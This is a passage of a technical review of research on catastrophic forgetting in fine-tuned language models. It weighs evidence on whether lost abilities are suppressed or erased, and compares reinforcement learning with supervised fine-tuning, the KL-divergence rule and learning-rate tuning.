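Some other tests also support the explanation. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B can answer with or without separate reasoning, and they lost less when the researchers trained them with reasoning off and tested them with it on. In another experiment, the researchers included samples of the teacher's answers in the training prompts but not in the test prompts, so that the student could learn to use the teacher's style only when the samples were present. This helped Qwen-235B and DeepSeek but did less for Llama-70B and Qwen-4B. Samples from a model other than the teacher never helped.

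*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) offers an independent hint. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, did worse when continuing flawed reasoning that it had not written itself. The paper suggests that RL may have tied the model's ability to a familiar style.

Changing only the tone of the training answers does little harm. Student models trained on answers they had written in the voice of a pirate kept nearly all their scores, except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate speech. If style causes the losses, the harm comes from changes in how the model works through a problem.

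However, retraining on the student's earlier answers pulls the model back towards its original behaviour in general, not just its original style, so it might reverse the drop whatever the cause. The experiments are stronger evidence that the ability survived than that style hid it.

Recovery was sometimes incomplete. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, retraining fully restored the Qwen students but left Llama-70B somewhat impaired. RL on Olympiads problems restored some students but not others. With only 200 problems per test, a student that seemed fully recovered could still have been several points worse.

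The researchers also gave Qwen-30B up to 64 attempts at each Olympiads problem, before and after it trained on Llama-8B's answers. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts rose but did not close. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, falls from 30% to 5%, the chance of solving it at least once falls by 25 points with one attempt but by less than 4 points with 64. More attempts will therefore narrow the gap wherever the damaged model still has some chance of success. The gap that remains at 64 attempts comes mostly from problems that the model now solves very rarely or never, and for those the experiment can't show whether the ability is lost or only very hard to reach.

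### Reasoning that stops early

A fine-tuned model may also skip its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on 2,674 chemistry examples could improve its chemistry performance while suppressing valid reasoning, and that Qwen3-14B behaved the same way. The paper gives accuracy for all answers and, separately, for answers with valid reasoning. As with the Greek filter, accuracy on the answers with valid reasoning may be too favourable if such reasoning remains mainly on easier questions.

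*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) shows why one failed repair is not enough to conclude that an ability is gone. It compares a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions with one trained on each solution only once. The first model lost more when both were fine-tuned further. After a stage that trained on answers without reasoning, its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the other model.

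Forcing the drilled model to begin a block of reasoning recovered only 6.5% of its extra loss after the answer-only stage, and 41% after ordinary instruction tuning. The model often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself in loops. This evidence alone might suggest that the ability was mostly lost.

The researchers then trained the damaged models on the starting model's own correct solutions to new problems. They had decided in advance to count the ability as suppressed rather than lost if this closed three-quarters of the gap within five updates. Because the solutions might simply have taught the models mathematics, they also trained on reasoned replies to chat prompts, which contained almost no mathematics. A few updates on how to reason brought the reasoning back, so they concluded that it had been suppressed. The ability is still unavailable to anyone who deploys the model without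 this extra training.

### Earlier accounts of hidden abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning usually leaves an ability intact and adds a thin "wrapper" to it. They trained small models to count letters in a string, most often the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly one more time than a, so the model could keep counting a and use a wrapper that added one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting ability and damaged the new one.

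They also tested models that write short stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models and a control that had never seen twists in its original training both wrote twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 updates, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% and the control in 31%. The fine-tuned model learned faster, so it had kept something useful. All the models were small and the tasks artificial. The researchers also detected less of the old counting ability after fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates.

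In a related explanation, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that a model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. A different prompt can then restore an ability that seemed lost. The two-mode experiment fits this account well, since changing a label in the prompt switched the loss of ability on or off.

### Facts that disappear and come back

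Facts about invented people make cleaner tests, because researchers know exactly what the model has learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model the biographies of 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

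To see whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models from the first 150 updates and to 96% for the model at the end of the run. The retraining questions contained none of the tested facts, so the model must have kept almost all of them.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that forgotten facts sometimes returned without any attempt to restore them. The researchers trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on new facts and tracked its recall of facts it already knew. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. Recall did not recover when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products.

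Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that affects all the old facts together. The new answers use words that the old answers don't, and training first pushes every prediction towards those words. To test this, they removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The result held across three seeds, but only for one small model.

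Even with the shift removed, the model slowly lost individual facts as training went on. Some of a model's knowledge can therefore be hidden while some is lost, and how much of each depends on when it is tested. A test at the lowest point of the collapse would have shown a large drop that more training on the same data would partly reverse.

### When 240 examples did better than 1,920

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* that more fine-tuning data could make a model worse at answering factual questions. They trained Llama models on questions about places and sorted the training facts by how often the starting model could already complete them. With batches of eight, 240 examples take 30 weight updates and 1,920 examples take 240 updates.

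The paper's summary gives a loss of up to 14%, but that figure compares different kinds of training data. When both training sets contained only facts the starting model had not known, Llama-3-8B scored 8.86 points lower after fine-tuning on 1,920 examples than on 240. Repeated runs with the larger set varied by less than a point, so noise is an unlikely explanation. But both scores come from fine-tuned models, so the difference does not measure a drop from the starting model.

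Ye and colleagues then reset some of the weights to their original values, starting with those that had changed most relative to their size. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in per cent on new questions about the same topics.

| How often the starting model knew the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 240, with 20% of weights reset | 1,920, with 20% of weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
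| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 59.1 | 54.8 |
| Up to a quarter of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| A quarter to half | 59.3 | 58.8 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| Half to three-quarters | 59.1 | 57.7 | 59.9 | 58.9 |
| More than three-quarters | 54.0 | 55.2 | 46.5 | 58.7 |

The extra data did harm mainly when the facts were unfamiliar. For the best-known facts, the larger set did slightly better. Training on unknown facts lowered scores by only 3.0 points on 14 topics that the training data did not cover, so most of the harm was to the topic being trained.

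In the first row, resetting 20% of the weights recovered 9.9 of the 10.4 points between the two models. But the same reset also improved the 240-example model, so a gap of 4.3 points remained when both were reset. On the 14 other topics, the reset models scored almost the same, at 54.2% and 54.5%.

This repair is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than a new prompt or training on unrelated text, because the recovered facts may have come from the restored original weights rather than from anything the fine-tuned model had kept. The 20% of weights that were reset accounted for more than 90% of the total change as Ye and colleagues measured it, so the reset undid much of the training.

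Their conclusion that up to 90% of the updates were unnecessary depends on that measure, which divides each weight's change by its original value. A weight that moves from 0.00001 to 0.00011 counts as a 1,000% change, while one that moves from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as a 10% change, even though the second moved 100 times as far. Resetting 60% of the weights left every model scoring below 4%, even though all the reset values came from a working model.

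### Traces of training on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can change a model's internal calculations even when it processes text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had trained on bad medical or financial advice.

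Researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its starting model on the openings of 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes each token. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the texts, then used the model itself to translate that difference into words. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, the words included "culinary" and "masterful". Adding the difference to a model's activations while it was writing made its output resemble the fine-tuning data.

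A GPT-5 agent that saw these results identified the general subject of the training, or something close to it, for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Most of the models were trained with LoRA, but in a discussion of an earlier version of the work, Minder and colleagues reported the same traces after training all the weights.

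The traces seem to come from overfitting to something that all the training examples share. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace from three models, the models' prediction error rose on the fine-tuning data. Error on unrelated text fell in two models, so the trace had been making their predictions slightly worse. It rose slightly in the third, about as much as in the control tests. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, though one model also learned the false facts less well.

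These tests measured prediction error rather than accuracy on a capability benchmark, and one can change without the other. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the correct one leads by 2.0 in the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The correct answer then has a probability of 88%. If a trace of the training reduces the lead to 1.5, the probability falls to 82% and the prediction error rises, but the model still chooses the correct answer. Accuracy changes only if the shift is large enough to reverse the order, as it was for many of the old facts in OLMo. A trace that makes words about baking more likely may never reverse the order of the answers on an arithmetic test.

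## Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts

Most comparisons of reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) use the same prompts for both methods, but the responses differ because RL trains on responses the model generates itself. SFT usually lowers scores on unrelated tasks much more than RL does. Experiments that vary the algorithm and the responses separately suggest that the difference in responses accounts for most of this gap.

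### Trade-off curves for a small model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or tool calls. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For SFT, they kept one correct response from DeepSeek-R1 to each mathematics problem and one from GPT-4o to each chemistry question. They measured forgetting on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and WinoGrande, a commonsense test about what an ambiguous word refers to.

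A model trained harder usually learns more and forgets more, so we would learn little from comparing one run per method. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings. The ranges they list allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its average score on the old benchmarks, and fitted a curve for each method to the models with the best trade-offs. Each curve shows how much general ability models trained with that method lose at a given accuracy on the new task.

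The RL curve was nearly flat. The SFT curve fell on all three tasks, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in old abilities. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities at moderate new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as accuracy neared its highest level. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

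Shenfeld and colleagues don't report how much results vary across seeds, but having many runs along a curve partly makes up for that. Picking the best models from noisy scores favors whichever method has more models to pick from. That was probably SFT, so this selection is unlikely to explain RL's advantage.

To look for changes that formatting could not explain, they also ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through an SFT model and an RL model with similar accuracy on the new task, and compared their internal representations with those of the starting model. On a scale where 1 means the pattern of similarities between texts is unchanged, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the layout of answers, although a changed representation doesn't necessarily mean a lost ability.

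### The KL rule

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that one number predicts forgetting, whatever the training method:

K = average over new-task prompts of KL(starting model ‖ fine-tuned model).

Forgetting is then a quadratic function of K. The rule would be useful in practice because K requires no data from the old tasks.

Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem, because RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times. The researchers trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. In the digit task, the network had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the image, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. Many different sets of output probabilities can therefore score 100%, just as a language model can word a correct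 answer in many ways.

In about 500 runs per method, counting checkpoints saved partway through, K explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. SFT and RL fell on the same curve. Two versions of SFT with different labels also fell on it, although their trade-offs between learning and forgetting differed. One version labeled every even digit 0, and the other chose randomly between 0 and 4.

The researchers then built correct SFT labels that were as close as possible to the starting network's predictions. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to "4", 0.2 to "0" and 0.5 to the odd digits combined. The closest labels that are always correct are "4" in 60% of cases and "0" in 40%. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. In the toy problem, then, RL's only protection against forgetting was its tendency to stay near the starting model.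 Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem to this effect for a simplified setting.

They compared K with other possible predictors in the toy problem.

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model as P | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model as P | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
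| Change in activations, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Both KL divergence and forgetting tend to grow during training, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither caused the other. But the distance the weights move also grows during training, and it predicted forgetting much less well. The two directions of KL divergence predicted forgetting almost equally well, so the toy problem gives little evidence about which direction matters.

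Another possible explanation was that RL changes only a few of the weights, as other researchers had reported. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern to rounding, since many of RL's updates are too small to change a weight stored in a 16-bit format. With 32-bit numbers, RL changed weights throughout the network and performed just as well.

In the language models, R² fell to 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL divergence and accuracy, and note that the fit's errors average zero. That is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so the zero average doesn't show that the scatter is noise.

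### Separating the algorithm from the responses

GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could matter. It trains on the model's own responses, and it also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by using four algorithms to train models on the chemistry questions.

| Source of the responses | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
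|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses from the current model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. SimPO, a relative of DPO, here raised the probability of a correct response relative to a wrong one from another model.

1–0 Reinforce kept old abilities about as well as GRPO, and SimPO lost them much as SFT did, so learning from wrong responses made little difference. The most informative comparison is between SFT and 1–0 Reinforce, because both raise the probability of correct responses with the same loss and differ only in the source of the responses and whether new ones are added during training. 1–0 Reinforce reached the same chemistry accuracy as SFT with a smaller KL divergence.

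If the responses matter more than the algorithm, SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs should cause as little forgetting as RL. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this only on the digit problem, where the SFT network matched its RL teacher on both the old and new tasks. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with language models, using responses saved during a GRPO run. SFT on those responses gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more.

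### Gains and drops on three target tasks

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. For SFT, they used only correct responses generated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows how many points the two larger models gained on the target tasks and lost on non-target tasks. REINFORCE is a simpler RL algorithm than GRPO.

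| Starting model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
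| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO gained at least as much as SFT on MMLU and Countdown, except that it gained one point less on MMLU with Qwen, and it lost almost nothing on other benchmarks. On IFEval, SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO in both models, but it also lost more on other benchmarks.

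The average drops include the two safety tests, but SFT also lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a conversation test in which a grader compares a model's replies with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. After GRPO on the same tasks, it won 41.2% and 42.0%. The model trained with SFT on Countdown seems to have stopped writing ordinary replies, perhaps because it treated every prompt as a puzzle. Part of these drops may therefore come from a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of knowledge.

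### The drops compared with seed noise

The SFT drops are too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. If each of the five non-target tests has at least 1,000 items, their average score has a standard error of at most 0.7 points. Across all four models and three tasks, SFT lowered the average by 5.6 to 38.5 points, while GRPO's effect ranged from a 0.6-point gain to a 3.4-point drop.

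Chen and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds. If it matched the standard deviation of 4.4 points measured in the Greek study, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The two smallest gaps between SFT and GRPO, 5.4 and 5.6 points, could then be noise. The other ten range from 11.4 to 38.7 points, and most are too large to be noise. Scores also dropped more with SFT than with GRPO in all twelve comparisons. If the methods were equivalent and the comparisons independent, the chance of all twelve favoring the same method would be about 1 in 2,000.

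For the GRPO runs, 4.4 points is probably far too high. Their twelve drops average 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1, even though they come from different models and tasks. That spread includes seed noise, so seed noise is unlikely to be much larger than a point. SFT runs may well vary more, because they move the model further.

### Which part of RL protects the model

RL can preserve other capabilities even without the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model that it often includes. Chen and colleagues trained with and without the penalty and found similar gains and drops, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without it, and the RL models still forgot little.

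The REINFORCE runs tested another component of GRPO, the advantage, which measures how far a response's reward is from its group's average. REINFORCE uses the raw reward instead. When rewards are 1 or 0, it learns only from correct responses, so it is almost the same algorithm as 1–0 Reinforce.

Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO in all six rows of the table, but forgot just as little on MMLU and Countdown. On IFEval, GRPO's advantage estimate may have helped limit forgetting. Llama gained about 18 points with either algorithm, but forgetting was 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, compared with 27.8 with SFT. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL limits forgetting mainly because it uses on-policy data, and they illustrate this with a simple mathematical model.

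### How fresh the responses need to be

On-policy data takes a lot of compute because the model must generate new responses throughout training. Chen and colleagues tried two versions with SFT that need less compute. In "Self-SFT", the starting model generates all the responses before training. In "Iterative-SFT", the current model generates a new set at the start of each epoch. Both keep only correct responses.

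Self-SFT gave little protection against forgetting. After training on MMLU, the drop in Llama 3.2 1B was 34.6 points with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on the larger model's responses and 0.3 with GRPO. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the drops were 14.0, 11.9 and 0.5, in the same order. Iterative-SFT did much better in two Qwen models trained on IFEval or MMLU, matching or exceeding SFT's accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting.

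Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to freshness, but repetition could also explain it. In the first epoch, both versions train on responses from the starting model. In the second, Self-SFT reuses those responses, while Iterative-SFT uses new ones. Drawing new responses from the starting model for every epoch would help separate the two explanations, because the responses would not repeat but would be no more on-policy than Self-SFT's.

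Training a model on its own earlier answers is not always harmful. In the experiments on imitating other models, students trained on answers they had written in a pirate's voice kept nearly all their scores. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate tenfold, Self-SFT caused less forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same target accuracy, even after ten epochs. The next section covers whether better-tuned SFT would close the gap with RL.

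### Exceptions to the KL rule

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL rule. In their two smaller models, GRPO always had both the smallest KL divergence and the smallest drop, as the rule predicts. But the rule was poor at predicting which of the two kinds of SFT would have the smaller drop.

| Starting model and target task | Self-SFT drop | Self-SFT KL | SFT drop | SFT KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
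| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 | 39.3 | 28.9 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | 796.7 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 896.1 | 29.5 | 846.6 |

The method with the larger KL divergence had the larger drop in only two of the six rows. Some of the reversals are too small to mean much, such as the 1.1-point difference for Llama on Countdown. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and drop was 0.52 (R² of about 0.27).

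Pooling the tasks probably makes the rule look worse than it is. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so a task with long responses can produce a large total even if each token changes little. GRPO on Countdown reached a KL divergence of 70.6 in Llama with no drop, while Self-SFT on MMLU reached 3.0 in Qwen with a drop of 14.0. The rule separates RL from SFT on a given task, but KL figures from different tasks are not comparable.

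Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report what looks like a stronger exception, in which their RL model kept old abilities better than their SFT model despite a larger KL divergence from the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and searched each version for its "circuit", the set of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) it relies on to answer those questions. The starting model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. After two epochs, SFT had kept 59.0% of those 297 and RL had kept 72.5%.

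SFT and RL disrupted the circuit about equally when accuracy on the science questions was below 50%, and diverged only at higher accuracy. This resembles the chemistry curve in *RL's Razor*, where SFT's losses were worst near the highest accuracies.

The study doesn't directly test the KL rule, though, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the unrelated benchmarks, while the rule concerns the new task. They also trained the RL model from the SFT model rather than from the original, so its better retention may mean that RL restored something SFT had disrupted. That would fit the evidence that lost abilities can often be recovered. The result comes from only one model. Repeating the circuit search on an unchanged model would show how much of the 13.5-point gap is noise.

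### The case for the advantage estimate

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, explain RL's advantage differently. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text, on seven question-answering datasets one after another. With prompts that asked for reasoning, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT and rose to 48.3% after GRPO. SFT on all seven datasets at once still lowered the score by 14.3 points.

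Lai and colleagues found the same pattern without images. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and then on medical exam questions. Their forgetting scores imply that GSM8K accuracy then fell from its peak by about 21 points under SFT and about 4 under GRPO.

GRPO's advantage for response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the rewards are equal, there is nothing to compare and the model doesn't change. GRPO therefore skips questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the given answer on every question. Lai and colleagues think this selectivity prevents unnecessary damage.

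The REINFORCE results count against part of this account, because REINFORCE updates the model on questions it always gets right, and the model still forgot little. But with rewards of 1 and 0, REINFORCE makes no update when every response is wrong, so skipping questions that are too hard could still help limit forgetting.

One of Lai and colleagues' experiments fits their explanation badly. Before training, they removed questions on which the model earned no reward. GRPO would have skipped most of these anyway, so forgetting should have stayed about the same. Instead, the average drop from each task's best score grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Some of the removed questions might have become learnable later, but seed noise could also produce a difference this large.

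In their experiments, one RL algorithm, ReMax, also caused forgetting. ReMax compares a sampled response with the model's most probable one. The model trained with it lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when prompted to reason, but gained 1.0 when prompted for a direct answer. It apparently still had the knowledge but used it badly when it reasoned, even though it had been trained on its own responses.

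The KL penalty mattered more here than in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Without it, GRPO kept its scores on the seven tasks, but training was unstable in the later stages and the researchers had to restart it several times. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, the score with reasoning prompts was 12.4 points below the starting model's.

### RL runs that also forget

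RL doesn't keep drops near zero for every model and test. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, and SFT to train the same two models on 40,000 worked solutions from Qwen3-32B. The table gives some of the models' scores on other subjects, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after RL | Qwen after SFT | Gemma before | Gemma after RL | Gemma after SFT |
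|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Science questions | 42.2 | 46.4 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 36.1 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 |
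| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |

RL lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 6.6 points, or about three standard errors, so that checkpoint did get worse at following instructions. But if seed noise were as large as in the Greek study, another run of the same recipe might not show the loss. The changes in tool use are less certain, because the tool-use scores are all consistent with a test of 97 items, which would have a standard error of about five points.

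The models that scored zero after SFT had learned to write long reasoning, and the science and tool-use tests stopped each response at 4,096 tokens, so many responses may have ended before the answer. Lost scientific knowledge alone can't explain the zeros, because guessing among a few options would score above zero. On HEAD-QA, which needs no written answer, Qwen's score didn't fall and Gemma's fell by 4.9 points.

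SFT also improved Qwen's AIME 2024 score more than RL did, raising it from 14.3% to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after RL. Comparing forgetting at the same level of mathematical skill would require trade-off curves like those of Shenfeld and colleagues.

### SFT with more and better responses

If the responses matter more than the algorithm, SFT on good enough responses should match RL. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17,391 mathematics problems in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics.

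The RL run sampled eight responses each time it used a problem, whereas SFT usually trains on one correct response per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore raised the number of SFT responses to match, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers.

| Training | Responses for SFT | Average on 12 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | – | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | 15,607 | 34.9 |
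| SFT on the RL-trained model's responses | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's responses | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mixture, 90% from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

SFT matched RL when its training data included enough responses from the RL-trained model. Hou and colleagues say that the mixture did better than RL, but its 0.6-point lead is no larger than the standard error of the difference, and they trained each model with only one seed. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and RL scored almost the same, at 42.6% and 42.5%.

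Both the source and the number of responses mattered. Using about nine times as many responses from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, added less than two points. The number of distinct responses mattered more than the amount of training. When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set over several epochs with the same computing budget, the average fell. This result makes it more plausible that repetition caused some of the damage in Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs.

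These averages measure how much a base model improved rather than how well it retained its abilities, and much of the improvement may come from better answer formatting. The base model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives about 10%. After SFT on the smaller set from Qwen3-14B, it scored 1.1%, so the grader probably couldn't read most of its answers. With the smaller sets, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for more than 70% of RL's lead over SFT.

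SFT also needed RL to match RL's results. The responses it needed for this came mostly from a model already trained with RL on the same problems, so anyone following this recipe would have to do the RL run first.

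## Training settings compared on the same demonstrations

SFT on the same demonstrations can cause severe forgetting or almost none, depending mainly on the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the forgetting reported for SFT comes from learning rates that are too high, and that lower rates often teach the target task about as well. Most of their runs fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool calls or bar-exam questions, with three seeds per setting. They measured retention in nine categories: programming, instruction following, truthfulness, general knowledge, commonsense, ambiguous references, mathematics and two kinds of safety behaviour.

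### Similar gains with very different losses

In the clearest example, Joshi and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on tool calls, using the same six retention benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Benchmark | Before | SFT, learning rate 0.00005, batches of 64 | SFT, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (target task) | 41.2 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
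| IFEval | 73.3 | 40.1 | 69.9 |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 36.1 | 45.7 |
| HellaSwag | 62.0 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| WinoGrande | 71.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| Average of the six | 65.0 | 54.3 | 63.5 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool calls, a difference of one question out of 97, and 9.27 points higher on the other benchmarks. Someone who compared only the tool-call scores would have picked the more damaging setting. Both runs went through the data twice, but the gentler run used smaller batches, so it made about four times as many updates, each at a fifth of the learning rate.

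Joshi and colleagues also reran part of Chen and colleagues' comparison of SFT and GRPO, including the worst case, in which Llama 3.1 8B had dropped 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT on MMLU. They took the original SFT learning rates from the released training script, then changed only the learning rate and batch size. Gains and drops are in points.

| Starting model and target task | Original SFT gain | Original SFT drop | Retuned SFT gain | Retuned SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
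|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

On MMLU with the 8B model, retuned SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost nothing elsewhere. It used a fifth of the original learning rate but eight times as many updates, so the learning rate summed over all updates was 1.6 times the original total. The size of each update therefore seems to matter more than the total amount of training.

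In the 1B model, SFT still lost 2.6 and 3.6 points more than GRPO. These gaps are much larger than the variation between seeds, so tuning closed most but not all of the difference in the small model. The comparison also favours SFT somewhat, because the researchers retuned SFT for retention but ran GRPO only at settings based on the earlier study. They left out Countdown, another task with large SFT losses, because the released demonstrations contained no reasoning.

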